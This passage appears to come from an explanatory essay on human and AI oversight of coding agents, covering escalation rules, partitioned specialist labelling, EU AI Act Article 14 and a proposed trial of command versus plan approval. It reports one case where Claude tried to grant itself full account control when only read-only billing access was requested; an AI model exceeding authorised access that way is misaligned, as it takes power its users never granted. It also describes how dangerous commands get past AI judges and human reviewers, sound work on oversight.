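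The judgments of Anthropic's testers measurably drifted in one direction during a session, though the testers were approving commands, not comparing responses. A company that employs labellers could look for similar drift by showing them some of the same pairs at the start and end of a shift, in random order. An audit needs this check most, because any drift in the auditors' verdicts directly changes the corrected estimate.

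### When the human answer sets the standard

Whether a command will delete a database is a question of fact, and a person's answer is fallible evidence. If an AI judge is right more often, the developer should give its answer more weight. But the user decides whether they are willing to lose the database, and an AI label can only predict that decision. In another case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. Nothing was technically wrong with the command, but nobody had authorised that much access.

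A user who clicks "reject" may be judging that a command is dangerous or saying that they want something else. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and people review 100,000 commands after an AI judge has checked them. The AI judge will have missed about 11 of the 100 dangerous commands. At the rate in Anthropic's study, people would catch fewer than one of those 11 (about 0.6 on average). At ten seconds a command, they would spend about 490 hours reviewing for each extra dangerous command they catch. If they reject 3% of commands, as Claude Code's users do, they will also reject about 3,000 harmless ones. These rejections are false alarms if read as warnings of danger, but many may be correct as statements of what the user wants, such as a different software library.

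The difference changes the escalation rule, (q − p)L > h. On a question of fact, q, the person's chance of being right, can be lower than the AI judge's p, as it was for the dangerous commands. On a question about the user's own wishes, q is close to 1 as long as the user understands the question and has thought about it. The rule becomes

(1 − p)L > h

If asking a person costs $1 and an error costs $20, the developer should ask whenever the AI judge's prediction is less than 95% likely to be right. Better AI judges will make such cases rarer, but they can't be more accurate than the person whose answer they are predicting.

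This holds only for the person whose wishes are at stake, because a crowd worker who guesses what another user would want is also making a prediction. The retests show that it doesn't hold for hurried answers either. If each answer matches the settled preference 80% of the time, the majority of three independent answers from the same person matches it about 90% of the time, so it may be worth asking again when the matter is important.

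For questions of fact, then, the scarce human labels should go where people have been shown to judge better than the AI, and eventually there may be no such cases. Reference labels can come from any more reliable source, such as running the program. But to find out what a population wants, a developer has to keep asking a random sample of it, no matter how good the AI labels are. In the experiment with personal information, users given ordinary personalised responses preferred them in 38.7% of comparisons and the impersonal version in 41.9%, while AI judges favoured the personalised responses much more often than users did.

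When a particular user has to authorise something, the developer has to ask that user, because an average of people's judgments can't replace the user's permission. The developer should ask rarely enough to keep the user's attention, and only about things that merit a decision, such as a plan, a spending limit, or a list of actions the agent must never take. An AI judge can then check each action against the user's answer.

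The law may also require human control regardless of whether it improves accuracy. Under the EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Most of the technical standards are still unfinished. Article 14 doesn't require a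 person to approve every output, and having a reviewer who catches one dangerous command in seven would be poor evidence that oversight is effective.

### Questions beyond any one expert

On some factual questions, no single person is a reliable judge, however much time they have. Specialists can still rule out answers in their own field, and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes using those judgments. For example, a cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may be sure that it isn't a heart disease.

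The method applies to questions with K possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the one in their field. A "yes" gives the right answer. A "no" rules out one of the K − 1 wrong answers, each with equal probability. If the AI system's own answer is wrong, it will therefore be the ruled-out one with probability 1/(K − 1), and if it is right, it never will be. So if the system gives the ruled-out answer in a share m of cases, its accuracy is

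A = 1 − (K − 1)m

If a system answering four-option questions gives the ruled-out answer 10% of the time, it is right 70% of the time. An evaluator can calculate this without knowing the correct answers.

Ruling out one option carries less information than naming the right one. To match the precision of one ordinary label, the developer needs

1 + (K − 2)/A

of these weaker labels. That is about 3.9 with four options and 70% accuracy. In one of the tests, a model had to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and was right about 22% of the time, so each ordinary label was worth about 65 weaker ones. The method therefore suits questions with few options and fairly accurate AI systems.

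Weak labels can also supplement ordinary ones. Yin and colleagues combined the two on medical abstracts sorted by disease type, which reduced the typical error of the accuracy estimate from 0.96 points to 0.73. They also used weak labels to guide an automatic search for better agent designs, and the resulting agents outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

Yin and colleagues generated the labels in these experiments from known answers instead of asking specialists, so every "no" was correct. Mistaken labels would distort the accuracy estimate considerably. For example, if there are four options, the AI system's true accuracy is 70%, and specialists wrongly say "no" to 10% of the cases that do belong to their field, then about 3% of the "no" labels rule out the correct answer. When the AI system gives the correct answer in one of those cases, it is counted as wrong, so its estimated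 accuracy falls to 64%. The method also needs a list of possible answers, which many open-ended tasks don't have.

### Measuring what human review adds

Anthropic's study shows how few dangerous commands people catch, but it gives little evidence of how much they add to a good AI judge, because only 116 of its 1,053 commands got past that judge. An independent group could test this better by randomly assigning developers, working on their own projects, to one of three arrangements: the AI judge alone, the AI judge plus a person who must approve every command it allows, or the AI judge plus a person who must approve only the plan. In the last arrangement, the AI judge would check each command against the approved plan.

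The researchers would swap in the text of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's study, but at random moments and using mostly commands known to get past the AI judge. They would also add harmless commands that look alarming, to measure false alarms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between people catching 10% and 5% of the commands the AI judge misses, they would need about 430 such commands in each group they compare.

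Planted commands test how well people judge facts. To test how well each arrangement respects what people want, the researchers would show the developers a plain description of a random sample of the agent's actions a day later and ask which ones they had wanted. Repeating some of the questions would show how stable the answers are. The main result would be the number of unwanted actions under each arrangement, compared with the hours of human attention it took. If approving plans prevented as many unwanted actions as approving commands, in a fraction of the time, developers could stop asking people about single commands. If neither did better than the AI judge alone, even with the developers' own work at stake, the time would be better spent on limiting what the agent can reach.
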